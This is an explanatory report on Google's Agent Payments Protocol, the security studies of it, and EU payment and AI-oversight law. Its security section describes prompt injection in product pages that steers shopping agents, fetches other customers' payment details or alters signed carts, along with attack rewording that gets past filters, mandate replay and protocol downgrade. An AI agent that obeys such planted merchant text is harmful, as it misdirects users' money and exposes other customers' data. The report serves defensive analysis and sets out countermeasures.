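2. The mandate contains the two hashes in place of the names, and the signature covers the hashes.
3. To buy from Alba, the agent sends the mandate together with Alba's name and salt. It keeps Brio's name and salt to itself.
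4. Alba hashes its own name with the salt and finds the result in the signed mandate. It now knows that the user approved it, but not which other shop the user considered.

Without the salt, Alba could hash the names of its competitors until one matched. Alba can still count the hashes and infer there is a second shop, so the Trusted Surface may add decoy hashes to hide the real number.

Splitting the mandates keeps more details private. The credential provider learns that the user paid Alba 115 euros, but not for which shoes. Alba doesn't need to know that the user would have paid 120, which it could use to raise the price. In a dispute, the shared hash lets an investigator match the two sets of records.

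The shared hash could itself reveal what was in the cart, because a credential provider could request likely carts from Alba and compare their hashes with the one in the mandate. To prevent this, AP2 requires merchants to sign with a method that includes a random element, so that two identical carts have different hashes. It gives ECDSA as an example, but some software runs ECDSA without randomness, so developers have to check how their software implements it. Unless the merchant adds a salt, AP2 rules out Ed25519, which agents use to identify themselves to shops in the card networks' schemes.

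This supports data minimisation, the principle that a company should receive only the personal data it needs. It has limits, though:

- The shopping agent sees both mandates, and it chooses which details to reveal. A manipulated agent could reveal too much.
- The payment token may contain the Payment Mandates, and it passes through the merchant on its way to the processor. If the merchant can read the token, or acts as its own processor, it can learn the user's price limit.
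- The Payment Mandate has an optional field for "risk signals" from the Trusted Surface. AP2 doesn't specify what goes in it, so an implementer could fill it with extensive data about the user's device.

### The case for AP2

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that payments need just as much accountability when nobody is present at the checkout. Banks and regulators will still ask what the user authorised and whether the agent kept to it. A tap on a screen leaves little evidence of either, but a mandate is a lasting record that outsiders can verify. If the user complained that the agent had bought the wrong model from Alba, an investigator could check the signatures, recompute the hash and see whether that model was on the approved list.

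The evidence helps establish who was at fault, but AP2 leaves liability to the payment networks and the law. PayPal, which supports the protocol, says real-world entities such as the user, the merchant or the issuer should be accountable, not the agent. Its examples omit the company that runs the agent, which may be responsible if the list of shoes was badly drafted.

AP2's greatest advantage is probably that its limits are designed to hold even when the language model fails. A spending limit in the agent's instructions is weak because injected text on a product page might make the model ignore it. The credential provider's software never reads that page. A manipulated agent could still pick the worst of the approved shoes, but the user would lose at most 120 euros, as long as someone enforces single use.

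Finally, an agent that doesn't have to wait for a person can act while the person is asleep or busy. The documentation's examples are buying shoes once they drop below $100 and buying two concert tickets close to the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. AP2's published limits suit the shoe purchase well. For the tickets, AP2 can enforce the $1,000 maximum but has no limit for "close to the stage". The agent would have to list acceptable tickets by product number in advance, or a developer would have to define a new kind of limit, which would work only with merchants that had added support for it.

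Little practical evidence supports any of these benefits so far. In 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they built their own. Google's sample agents use simulated payment services.

### What AP2 leaves to implementers

The specification does not cover how the user's words are turned into limits. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service each have accurate records, but none connects the charge to the task.

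AP2 should prevent this if the shop insists on a mandate, because a search alone gives the agent no reason to obtain one. But the agent might still hold an open mandate from an earlier task that covers the shirt. That mandate would be valid but would not contain the new instruction. Luitel recommends that the provider keep the original request and that the user approve a structured version of it. AP2 requires the approval, but it has no published field for the user's own words. If the agent misread "road-running shoes" and listed trail shoes, and the user approved the list without noticing, the signed record would support the shop.

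Developers and companies also have to settle several practical matters:

- **Expiry:** AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs, but the expiry date is optional.
- **Cancellation:** the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates. AP2 sets out no procedure for telling shops and credential providers that a user has withdrawn one.
- **Trust in agents:** AP2 doesn't specify how a merchant decides which agents to deal with.
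- **Delegation:** version 0.2 doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate on to another agent.
- **Disputes:** AP2 sets no rules on how long companies keep the records or how they use them. It also provides no automatic way to retrieve a Checkout Mandate, so a credential provider that holds only the Payment Mandate can't look up what the user bought.

Shops can also choose not to use AP2. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, it is an optional extension that is active only when both the shop and the agent's platform support it. Without AP2, the agent may have to send the user to an ordinary checkout page. If the agent has access to a saved card, it could pay there itself, and no one would check the purchase against the mandate.

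## Security tests of the Agent Payments Protocol

In 2026, several research groups tested whether AP2 protects a user whose agent reads text from a dishonest merchant. They found that planted text could change the agent's choice while every signature remained valid. Other groups examined whether someone could use the same mandate twice.

### Planted text and the agent's choice

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent followed AP2's original version, 0.1, with the user present. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. With honest product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials. When the researchers added instructions for the agent to one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials. In six of those trials, the product clearly conflicted with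 something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, it partly matched the request, so a user would have had less reason to object.

In another ten trials, the attacker was the user. The agent revealed another customer's data in two of them and went part of the way towards accessing such data in three more.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 72 to 100 per cent for the ranking attack and 6 to 51 per cent for the data leak. The study covered only one shopping task and one model, and Google has since released several newer models. The researchers used their own test build with invented customers. They measured rankings, so the results don't show how many users would have bought the shoes.

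A larger study in September used Google's own sample code for version 0.2, unmodified. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant, and tested three attacks:

- **Credential lookup:** the agent fetched another customer's payment details in 45 of 50 trials. These were labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers.
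- **Altered cart:** the signed cart contained an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total in 28 of 50 trials.
- **Steered choice:** the agent recommended a more expensive product in 66 of 90 trials, although a cheaper one also met the request.

The researchers improved the wording of the credential and cart attacks over three rounds, and these figures come from the third round. The success rates in the first round were 32 and 14 per cent, so the third-round figures indicate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

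The steered choice is the hardest of the three to prevent, because the planted text makes a false factual claim about the products instead of giving an instruction, and the agent draws the conclusion itself. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages therefore does not prevent the attack. Across 17 Google models, it worked in 23 to 73 per cent of trials. Newer models were not reliably safer. The rate was 23 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in the sample code, and 73 per cent for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attack worked in 41 per cent of trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested a different product. Models can evidently learn to verify a seller's claims, but a wallet that receives a mandate cannot control which model the customer's agent runs on.

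Louck and colleagues also tried to steer the product choice of Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. An honest version of the page never had this effect. The trials were few, but they suggest that Google's filter works better on text that users type than on text that the assistant reads, which is how merchants' text reaches an agent.

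### Reused mandates

A mandate can also cause a wrong payment without any manipulation. If an agent sends a payment, receives no answer and tries again, the user may pay twice. Someone with access to a company's logs could copy a mandate and submit it elsewhere.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated such cases for version 0.1. The researchers, who work at eBay, first built a verifier that checked only a mandate's signature and expiry. It accepted every reused or redirected mandate. They then tested two further checks:

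- **Single use:** the verifier accepts each mandate's nonce only once. This stopped repeats at the same shop, but it did not stop someone from using a mandate for the first time at the wrong shop.
- **Context:** the mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, which the verifier recomputes for each request. This stopped redirected mandates but not repeats at the same shop.

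Together, the checks stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate payment. At 10,000 requests per second, they added about 1.2 milliseconds to the 2.5 milliseconds it takes to check the signature. The perfect result is unsurprising, because a verifier can always recognise a repeated mandate if it keeps a complete record of used ones, and can't if it keeps none. The simulation is better evidence that the checks add little delay than of how often real payment systems lack them.

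Version 0.2 largely addresses redirection because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires hashes in every closed mandate. It protects less well against repeats, because other companies may still accept a reused open mandate.

Companies that do keep track must check and record each mandate in a single step, because otherwise two requests that arrive together can both pass the check before either is recorded. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, measured this with two server processes. The system spent the same money twice in 30 per cent of trials when the gap between checking and recording was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57 per cent when it was 2 milliseconds, and in every trial when the requests were synchronised. Louck lists 14 flaws in AP2 version 0.2 that do not depend on the language model, so a better model would not remove them. Most of the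 evidence for these flaws comes from analysing the code, though Louck also ran one of the attacks from start to finish.

An attacker may also be able to bring back the old version's weaknesses. On a testbed, Aviv and colleagues directed a shopping agent to an endpoint that supported only version 0.1. The agent accepted the endpoint and lost the newer protection against reuse, but later signature checks still passed. They recommend that an agent abandon the purchase unless the protocol version matches exactly.

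### Five deployments and 48 threats

AP2 leaves companies to decide how to connect their agents and tools, and Aviv and colleagues studied how that choice affects security. They distinguish five deployments:

- one agent each for the buyer and the seller
- the same, with a separate tool server on each side
- several cooperating agents on each side
- a marketplace that deals with the buyer on behalf of many sellers
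- one tool server that both sides share

Eight of the 48 threats found were rated "High" in at least one deployment. Ten of the 48 involve manipulating what an agent reads or does. The others include stolen signing keys, compromised software, reused mandates and missing evidence.

One of the eight is planted text that distorts the agent's information before anyone signs a mandate. Its score combines two numbers. The first, 8.3, comes from CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws that reflects how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. The second is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, each of which gets 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how far it makes the threat worse. Here five factors get 0.5, four get 1 and one gets 0, which adds up to 6.5. The researchers average the two numbers and multiply by 0.97, a small discount for attacks that have worked only in tests:

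(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

The High band starts at 7.0. The score ranks how serious a threat is before a company adds any protection. It does not give the probability of an attack or the money a user might lose.

Small changes in judgement can also change a threat's band. If one factor fell by half a point, the score would be 6.9, or Medium. Averaging also favours threats that are specific to AI. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no AI factors would get an overall score of 4.9. Mandate reuse has a CVSS score of 8.9, higher than that of planted text, but its overall score is only 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with several, so a company that fixed only the eight High threats would leave it unfixed.

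Eight outside experts applied the same method to a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell into the original band. So different people can apply the method consistently, but their agreement is not evidence that the scores predict actual losses.

The researchers also built five demonstrations that together cover all eight High threats. The return to version 0.1 was one. In three others:

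- A merchant's competitor used a shared tool server to trigger operations reserved for the credential provider.
- A small merchant obtained a payment token belonging to another merchant's customer, because their credential provider did not keep its clients' records apart.
- A fraudster with a stolen card put false information in AP2's field for risk signals and avoided an extra identity check.

These attacks worked on a testbed that the researchers had built with the necessary weaknesses. They show what could go wrong in a real deployment, but not how many deployments have the same weaknesses. The tests also did not include the card networks and issuers, whose fraud checks might have blocked some of the payments.

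### Would the user notice?

In the fifth demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. A malicious merchant supplies misleading terms, and a faulty update has weakened the part of the agent that should warn the user. The agent proposes a limit of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees no warning, accepts the merchant's explanation and approves. The agent later buys the camera for $80. Every signature is valid, and the purchase is within the signed limit.

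The signatures show that nobody has changed the record since the user approved it, but not that it matches what the user wanted. In the basketball test, a mandate for the promoted shoes would have been as valid as one for the best pair.

A user who is present can read the final cart, and whether that helps depends on what has gone wrong:

- **An extra item or a higher price** appears on the approval screen, so a careful user can catch it.
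- **The wrong brand** is also visible, if the user asked for a particular one.
- **A needlessly expensive product** is harder to spot. The cart shows the product and its correct price, but not the cheaper one that the agent passed over. The user would have to go back to the search results or already know the usual price.
- **Another customer's payment details** may never appear in the cart, because the agent fetches them before the cart exists.

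None of the studies tested real shoppers, so it is unknown how many would catch these errors. In the camera demonstration, too, the user's approval was part of the scenario.

When the user is absent, the last human check is the user's earlier approval of the limits, which planted text may already have influenced. In the running shoes example, a misleading product page at Alba could lead the agent to list only Alba's most expensive pairs under 120 euros. If the user approved that list, the purchase would pass every later check. The user could compare the list with other offers, but would then be doing some of the shopping they had delegated. If the user also had to review the cart, they could miss out on limited-run tickets, which Google gives as a use for this mode.

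### Defences and the evidence for them

#### Checks outside the model

The best-supported defences use ordinary code that never reads the merchant's descriptions. Louck and colleagues designed several, including one that stops the agent from naming the customer whose payment methods it requests. The credential provider identifies the customer from the login session instead, so a manipulated agent can't request another customer's payment methods. A program checked every possible state of a small version of this design, with three users and two sessions, and found no leak.

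Another check compares the signed cart with the products and prices that the merchant displayed. It rejects changed prices, wrong totals and items that were not on display, and a related check rejects payment to a different merchant. Together with rules against reused mandates, these checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the study. But they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from steered choices, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be useful.

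Companies can also look for weaknesses before launch. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner for AP2 systems that found 14 of the 18 weaknesses on their testbed. One of the four it missed involved planted text in a deployment with several agents. A scan that finds no weaknesses is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist manipulation.

#### Tighter limits

AP2's own limits can stop many wrong payments if somebody fills them in. Google's sample agent for absent users sets a maximum amount and a list of approved payees, but its sample for users who are present sets no limits at all. Louck and colleagues applied the two limits to carts from successful attacks on 27 models:

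| Change to the purchase | Cases | Result with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different merchant | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum of $349 stopped all of them |
| Extra item, same total | 597 | The maximum stopped none of them |
| More expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |

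The researchers applied the limits to results they had already collected. They have not yet run the steered-choice attack on the sample agent that sets these limits.

One proposed rule for choices that no limit catches is to ask the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a more expensive product than the request requires. The rule flagged all 68 steered choices, but it also led to unnecessary questions. In 24 honest purchases where the more expensive product was the right one, it triggered a question in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the 8 with one. Stating a budget avoids these questions, but it also lets a merchant steer the agent towards anything within that budget. The rule also misses a worse product at the same price. It works only if the user reads the questions, and frequent questions could cause approval fatigue.

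#### Isolating untrusted text

Another approach is to keep merchants' text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions. CaMeL, a general design for AI agents, separates the component that plans and acts from the one that reads untrusted text. According to Louck and colleagues, this lowers performance on ordinary tasks by several percentage points. For AP2, Aviv and colleagues recommend that the agent be able to take a price from merchants' text but never use that text to justify a higher limit or a missing restriction. Ordinary code would enforce this rule, which would have prevented the problem with the $80 camera.

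None of these studies measured how well isolation works in an AP2 purchase. Isolation should help against planted instructions, but it would probably help less against false claims, because an agent that compares products has to take some facts from the seller.

Filters that search text for attacks have a weaker record. Debi and colleagues recommend them but did not test any. Louck and colleagues included one in their defence, then had language models reword the attacks to get past it. After rewording, 79 per cent of the instructions aimed at the cart and 17 per cent of those aimed at the credential lookup passed the filter. It also blocked 12 per cent of a set of legitimate but unusual texts, such as long return policies and developer manuals, so a shop that relied on it would lose legitimate sales.

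### Google's response

Louck and colleagues reported the credential-lookup attack through Google's vulnerability programme. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the fix depends on another issue. The attack still worked on the sample code when the researchers published their study in September. They reported the steered choice separately, and Google was still reviewing that report.

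According to AP2's documentation, limits keep the worst-case damage from a manipulated agent "strictly bounded". The tests partly support this, because the payee list and a tight maximum stopped every redirected payment and every raised price. But the protection depends on the limits set in the mandate, and in the camera demonstration the signed maximum was 60 per cent above what the user had asked for. No limit applies to the credential lookup, because it happens before there is a mandate.

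It should be easier to stop one customer's agent from fetching another customer's details than to stop merchants from steering an agent's choice of product. An ordinary access check at the credential provider would prevent the first attack. The second resembles misleading advertising, which also works on people. Marketplaces could punish merchants for false claims, and developers could train agents to check those claims, but AP2 cannot verify what a merchant writes about a product.

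## European rules on customer authentication

In the European Union, even when there is a valid mandate for an online payment, the payer's bank must usually check that the payer is taking part and link that check to a particular amount and payee. An agent can easily meet this requirement if it fills a cart and waits for the user's approval, but often can't if it shops while the user is asleep.

### Two factors, one amount and one payee

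The requirement comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which the EU adopted in 2015. Its rules on strong customer authentication have applied since September 2019. The payer must provide at least two of three factors:

- **Knowledge:** something only the user knows, such as a PIN.
- **Possession:** something only the user possesses, such as a phone.
- **Inherence:** something the user is, such as the owner of a particular fingerprint.

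The factors must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one can't use it to obtain another. A passkey unlocked by fingerprint can supply two factors, possession and inherence, in one step.

For online payments, PSD2 also requires "dynamic linking". Suppose the agent has found the running shoes at Alba for 115 euros. The bank's app shows the user the amount and the shop's name, the user approves the payment with a fingerprint, and the app produces a code that works only for a payment of 115 euros to Alba. The code fails if somebody raises the amount to 130 euros. AP2's hashes do a similar job, but they also cover the contents of the cart, which the bank's code doesn't. A user who sees only "Alba, 115 euros" can't tell whether the agent chose road shoes or trail shoes.

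PSD2 does not mention AI, but the law firm Taylor Wessing considers that it applies to payment agents and notes that the authentication methods are "strongly tied to a person". A PIN that the user has shared with an agent is no longer something only the user knows, and an agent has no fingerprint. An agent can hold its own secret key, but that key identifies the agent rather than the user. The definition of the authentication factors therefore in effect legally requires a person to take part, but it doesn't require that person to read the screen carefully or understand the purchase.

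### Payments that banks may exempt

A technical standard under PSD2, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, lets banks skip strong customer authentication for some payments. These exemptions matter most for an agent whose user is away:

| Exemption | Main conditions | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value online payment | At most €30, and since the last authentication either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments | Small purchases, until the counter runs out |
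| Trusted beneficiary | The payer has put the payee on a list at the bank, using strong customer authentication | Repeated purchases at one shop, with no fixed maximum |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee each time, with authentication at the start | Subscriptions |
| Transaction risk analysis | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Most everyday purchases, if they look normal |
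| Secure corporate process | A dedicated process for business customers that the regulator accepts as equally secure | Company agents that pay invoices |

A separate exemption for contactless payments in shops goes up to €50 per payment.

For transaction risk analysis, a payment service provider calculates its fraud rate over a quarter by dividing the value of its fraudulent online payments by the value of all its online payments of the same type. For cards, the rate may not exceed 0.13 per cent to exempt payments up to €100, 0.06 per cent up to €250, and 0.01 per cent up to €500. A bank with €2 billion of online card payments in a quarter could have up to €1.2 million of fraud and still exempt the 115-euro shoes. To exempt a €400 suitcase, it could have no more than €200,000 of fraud. The limits for credit transfers are stricter, from 0.015 down to 0.005 per cent.

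Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must look for signs such as abnormal spending or an unusual device or location. An agent that runs on a virtual machine in a data centre, as Meta's Muse does, may look unusual in all these respects until banks learn to recognise it.

The exemptions are optional for banks, and neither the user nor the agent can insist on one. Banks have reason to be careful with them, because under PSD2 a payer who did not have to authenticate bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

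The corporate exemption has no maximum amount and doesn't require a person to authenticate each payment, so a company's large invoice payments may involve less human participation than a consumer's purchase of shoes.

### Buying shoes with the user present or absent

#### The user approves the final cart

If the user is present, the agent can prepare the purchase and the user can authenticate the payment as for any other online purchase. The amount and the payee are known, so the bank can link its authentication code to both.

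The approval screen may belong to a wallet or a shopping app instead of the bank. Under the planned Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2, wallet operators that check the authentication factors for tokenised cards would need an outsourcing agreement with the payer's bank. The bank could audit their security and would remain fully liable if they failed to apply the check. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April also requires strong customer authentication when a user creates or replaces a card token online. An issuer could no longer activate an agent's token just because it recognised the customer's device.

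This arrangement is the safest in law, but it is still per-action approval, so approval fatigue remains a risk.

#### The user sets limits and leaves

Suppose the user approves "one of these four pairs, from Alba or Brio, for at most 120 euros" and goes to bed. In AP2's absent-user flow, the user proves their identity when approving these limits. An ordinary linked code isn't possible then, because the final amount isn't set and the payee could be either shop. PSD2's technical standard lets a payer approve a batch of payments with one code, but the code must match the total amount and the specified payees.

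Taylor Wessing distinguishes consent from authentication. Under PSD2, a payer can consent to a series of payments in the form agreed in their contract with the payment service provider. The contract could therefore allow an agent to make purchases that meet criteria the user has set. Strong customer authentication is harder to satisfy because the contract can't waive it.

When the agent finds the shoes at three in the morning, the bank can apply an exemption, ask the user to authenticate, or refuse the payment. The 115-euro price is too high for the low-value exemption, which leaves transaction risk analysis or a trusted-beneficiary entry for Alba. A signed AP2 mandate may reassure the bank, but it isn't an exemption. If the bank uses neither of the two remaining exemptions, the user wakes up to an approval request, and the shoes may have sold out by then. Whether an agent can buy unattended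 in Europe therefore depends largely on how much risk the bank will accept.

#### The user gives the merchant a standing mandate

The user could instead agree that Alba will send a new pair every six months and charge at most 120 euros each time. Each charge would then be a merchant-initiated transaction, a payment that the merchant triggers under an earlier agreement, without the payer taking part. The user authenticates with the payment service provider when setting up the arrangement online, and later charges need no authentication.

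The word "mandate" has a narrower meaning here than in AP2. The Council's April text defines it as the payer's authorisation for the payee to initiate a payment, given to the payee and, either directly or through the payee, to the payer's bank.

The planned regulation would create a similar route for bank transfers. A payee could request recurring transfers, even of varying amounts, if its agreement with the payer covers their frequency and amounts. The payer would have to instruct the bank accordingly, using strong customer authentication. Banks could offer this from the day the regulation enters into force, well before most of its other rules apply.

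Both routes suit a subscription better than a shopping agent. They tie the user to one merchant, which decides when to charge, but the agent was meant to compare Alba with Brio.

### Whether an agent's purchase is merchant-initiated

Agent providers would benefit greatly if they could label every unattended purchase "merchant-initiated". PSD2 does not define the term. The new regulation will define it, partly because legislators found that companies understood it differently and sometimes abused it to avoid authentication.

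Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the label won't fit. Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, relies on Articles 3(67) and 91 of the position that the Council adopted on 29 October 2026. The argument runs as follows:

1. The test is who triggers the payment. A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered it.
2. The customer must have given the mandate to the merchant. A shopper's mandate typically goes to the agent.
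3. The mandate must rest on an agreement between the customer and the merchant. The user who sends an agent to look for shoes usually has no such agreement with the shop.
4. Article 91(2) lifts the authentication requirement only for payments that happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

Only the standing mandate to the merchant remains. Marking the payment differently in 3-D Secure, the messaging system that shops and issuers use to authenticate online card payments, does not help either. A merchant could use the system's "other payment" code for an agent's purchase, but as Berryman notes, the code records only what the sender calls the payment.

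The April compromise text supports this reading. It has the same rules under different numbers, with the definition in Article 3(56) and the authentication rules in Article 85. Its definition requires a mandate authorising the payee to place the payment order, an agreement between payer and payee for products or services, and payments that need no "specific action of the payer" to trigger them. Berryman says the October definition is unchanged in substance.

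A defender of the merchant-initiated route could point to AP2's open Checkout Mandate, which names Alba as an approved shop and which Alba receives before the sale. The user acted only once, hours earlier, and software later chose the shoes. The April text also requires authentication where "the payer" places a payment order, without adding "or somebody acting for the payer". On this view, the agent's order is not an action of the payer.

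This reply is weaker than Berryman's argument. An open AP2 mandate lets the agent buy from Alba, not Alba decide to charge the user. The regulation's definition of a payment transaction also covers orders placed by the payer "or on his behalf", which fits an agent's order well. And if software could remove the payer from a purchase just by pressing the button, any shop could avoid authentication by offering customers a simple buying program, which would defeat the purpose of defining the term.

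The case is less clear for a merchant's own agent. If Alba's agent monitors the wear on a customer's shoes and orders a replacement under a standing agreement, Alba triggers the payment, and the definition seems to fit. The customer would then rely on the seller's software to decide when to buy from the seller. The April text gives merchant-initiated transactions the same consumer protection as direct debits, except for the unconditional right to a refund.

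### What else the new regulation would change

The regulation also lets users set spending limits that the agent can't change. *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (Council of the EU, 2026), which reproduces the agreement between the EU institutions, says banks should let users set these limits for each means of payment, per transaction or per period. If the user asks online to raise a limit, the bank should require strong customer authentication and wait four hours by default before applying the increase. The delay gives a user under a fraudster's influence time to notice the fraud, although the user can shorten it in advance or opt out.

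Such a limit would help with two weaknesses found in the tests of AP2. A weekly maximum of 150 euros would stop an agent from buying a second 115-euro pair under the same open mandate, even if no other company kept track of purchases. If a user was misled into approving an $80 limit for a $50 camera, any lower limit they had set with the bank would still apply. But a card limit covers everything the user buys with the card, so it works best on a card or account reserved for the agent.

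Banks would also have to monitor payments for fraud before executing them. They could compare a payment with the payer's usual behaviour, devices and spending. If a bank suspects fraud, it should contact the payer and explain the risk, which brings a person back into the process. The duty to contact the payer doesn't apply to instant credit transfers in euros, because the money has to arrive within ten seconds. For these payments, the bank must decide using its monitoring and any other information it has. An agent that pays by instant transfer would therefore bypass this human check.

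#### Authentication as evidence of consent

Strong customer authentication doesn't establish what the user agreed to. Under the agreed text, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the manner agreed with the bank. If the user denies authorising a payment, a record of successful authentication is not necessarily enough to prove otherwise.

Taylor Wessing goes further and argues that if an agent buys a product that doesn't meet the customer's criteria, the payment would generally count as unauthorised. The provider that let the customer use the agent would then usually bear the loss. This is plausible for the absent user who asked for road shoes and got trail shoes, since the contract would have limited the consent to road shoes. It is less convincing if the user saw the final cart and authenticated the payment, because that user consented to paying Alba 115 euros and would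 probably have to rely on the right to return the shoes. A provider that lets users approve the final cart therefore gains some legal protection, even if the users don't read the cart.

### When the new rules will apply

The European Commission proposed the regulation in 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached an agreement in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0.

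*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explained a few days later that Parliament still has to hold its second reading before the text is signed and published. The committee's chair has said she would recommend accepting the Council's text without amendments, so major changes are unlikely.

Sources differ slightly on when the new rules will start to apply. *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, a PwC briefing on the April text (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026), gives 21 months after entry into force for most rules and 27 months for a service that checks the payee's name. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency report on the October vote, gives 18 to 21 months after publication. If the rules are published in early 2027, most would apply from the second half of 2028. Until then, PSD2 governs agent payments.

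The exemption limits may change too. The April text requires the European Banking Authority (EBA) to draft new standards on transaction risk analysis, and also leaves other exemptions to technical standards. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, expect more clarity on risk analysis, trusted beneficiaries and low-value payments. For unattended agents, those standards could matter more than the definition of a merchant-initiated transaction, because they will determine how often a bank may approve a payment without involving the user.

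### Fraud with and without authentication

Strong customer authentication is probably the largest test of mandatory human participation in payments. The Commission's evaluation of PSD2 found strong authentication "highly successful in reducing fraud". In August 2024, the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without, especially for cards. The fraud rate for card payments was about ten times as high when the payee was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required.

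Authentication doesn't account for all of that tenfold difference. Payments to distant merchants involve different goods, shops and criminals, and some would be riskier under any rules. Within Europe, the comparison can understate the effect of authentication. Banks use risk analysis to exempt the payments that look safest, so the unauthenticated group contains many payments that would have had little fraud anyway. A fair test would apply authentication at random to similar payments.

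Fraudsters have also moved towards persuading payers to make payments themselves. European statistics distinguish between payment orders that a fraudster issues or alters and those that a fraudster manipulates the payer into making. In the second case the payer is present, has both factors and approves the correct amount to the payee shown on the screen. In December 2025 the EBA and ECB reported total payment fraud of €4.2 billion for 2024. Users bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, mainly because of scams of this kind. Their share is high partly because banks normally refund unauthorised payments, while users tricked into approving a payment have often had no right to a refund.

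Manipulation can account for a large share of successful fraud even when authentication works. Suppose that of 100 attempted frauds, 60 use stolen card details and 40 manipulate the payer. If authentication stops 54 of the 60 thefts and none of the 40 scams, 46 frauds succeed instead of 100. Manipulation then makes up 87 per cent of the remaining fraud, although the number of scams hasn't changed.

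This suggests that human approval of agents' payments works well against a thief who has copied a token or password, but much less well against a false story that the user believes. The legislators seem to agree, since the new regulation adds the four-hour delay and a right to refunds for victims of fraudsters who impersonate their bank. An agent can also pass on a false story without intending to deceive, as in the steered-choice attack on AP2, and the resulting purchase passes every check in this system if the user authenticates it.

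Fraud statistics are unlikely to show how often this happens. The 2024 figures predate the widespread use of shopping agents, and a customer who pays a real shop the displayed price for needlessly expensive shoes will usually not be counted as a fraud victim.

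## Human oversight and automated decisions in EU law

European payment law requires a person to take part in a payment but doesn't require that they be able to spot a mistake. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a higher standard for human supervision, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and an ordinary shopping agent isn't one of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has a broader scope. It restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone, and it limits the personal data that companies may use.

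### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a bank employee who oversees a system that scores loan applicants, the list means roughly this:

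- The employee understands what the system can and can't do, and can detect anomalies such as a sudden rise in refusals.
- The employee stays aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- The employee can interpret a score correctly.
- The employee can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or can disregard or reverse its output.
- The employee can stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

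Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect an overseer's first decision of the day as easily as a later one. The Act requires the provider to make overseers aware of the bias, which is easier than preventing it.

A stop button is also less useful for payments than for most machines, because it doesn't reverse payments already made. If an employee stops an agent that has paid out 100 of 200 approved loans, a safe state presumably means that the agent completes or cancels the current payment and starts no others.

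The AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". If a system only recommends a loan, the employee has time to read the file, so the main concern is automation bias. If the system grants the loan and pays it out, the employee can do little beforehand except set limits, and needs alarms and a fast way to stop the system. The Act does not specify which measures each level of autonomy requires. The provider chooses them, and either builds them into the system or specifies what the deployer must do.

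Oversight rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply when a bank compares a customer's selfie with their passport photo, because the bank is only verifying a claimed identity.

### Logs and the deployer's duties

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 12 doesn't specify hashes or signatures, so a provider has to decide how to protect the logs against tampering.

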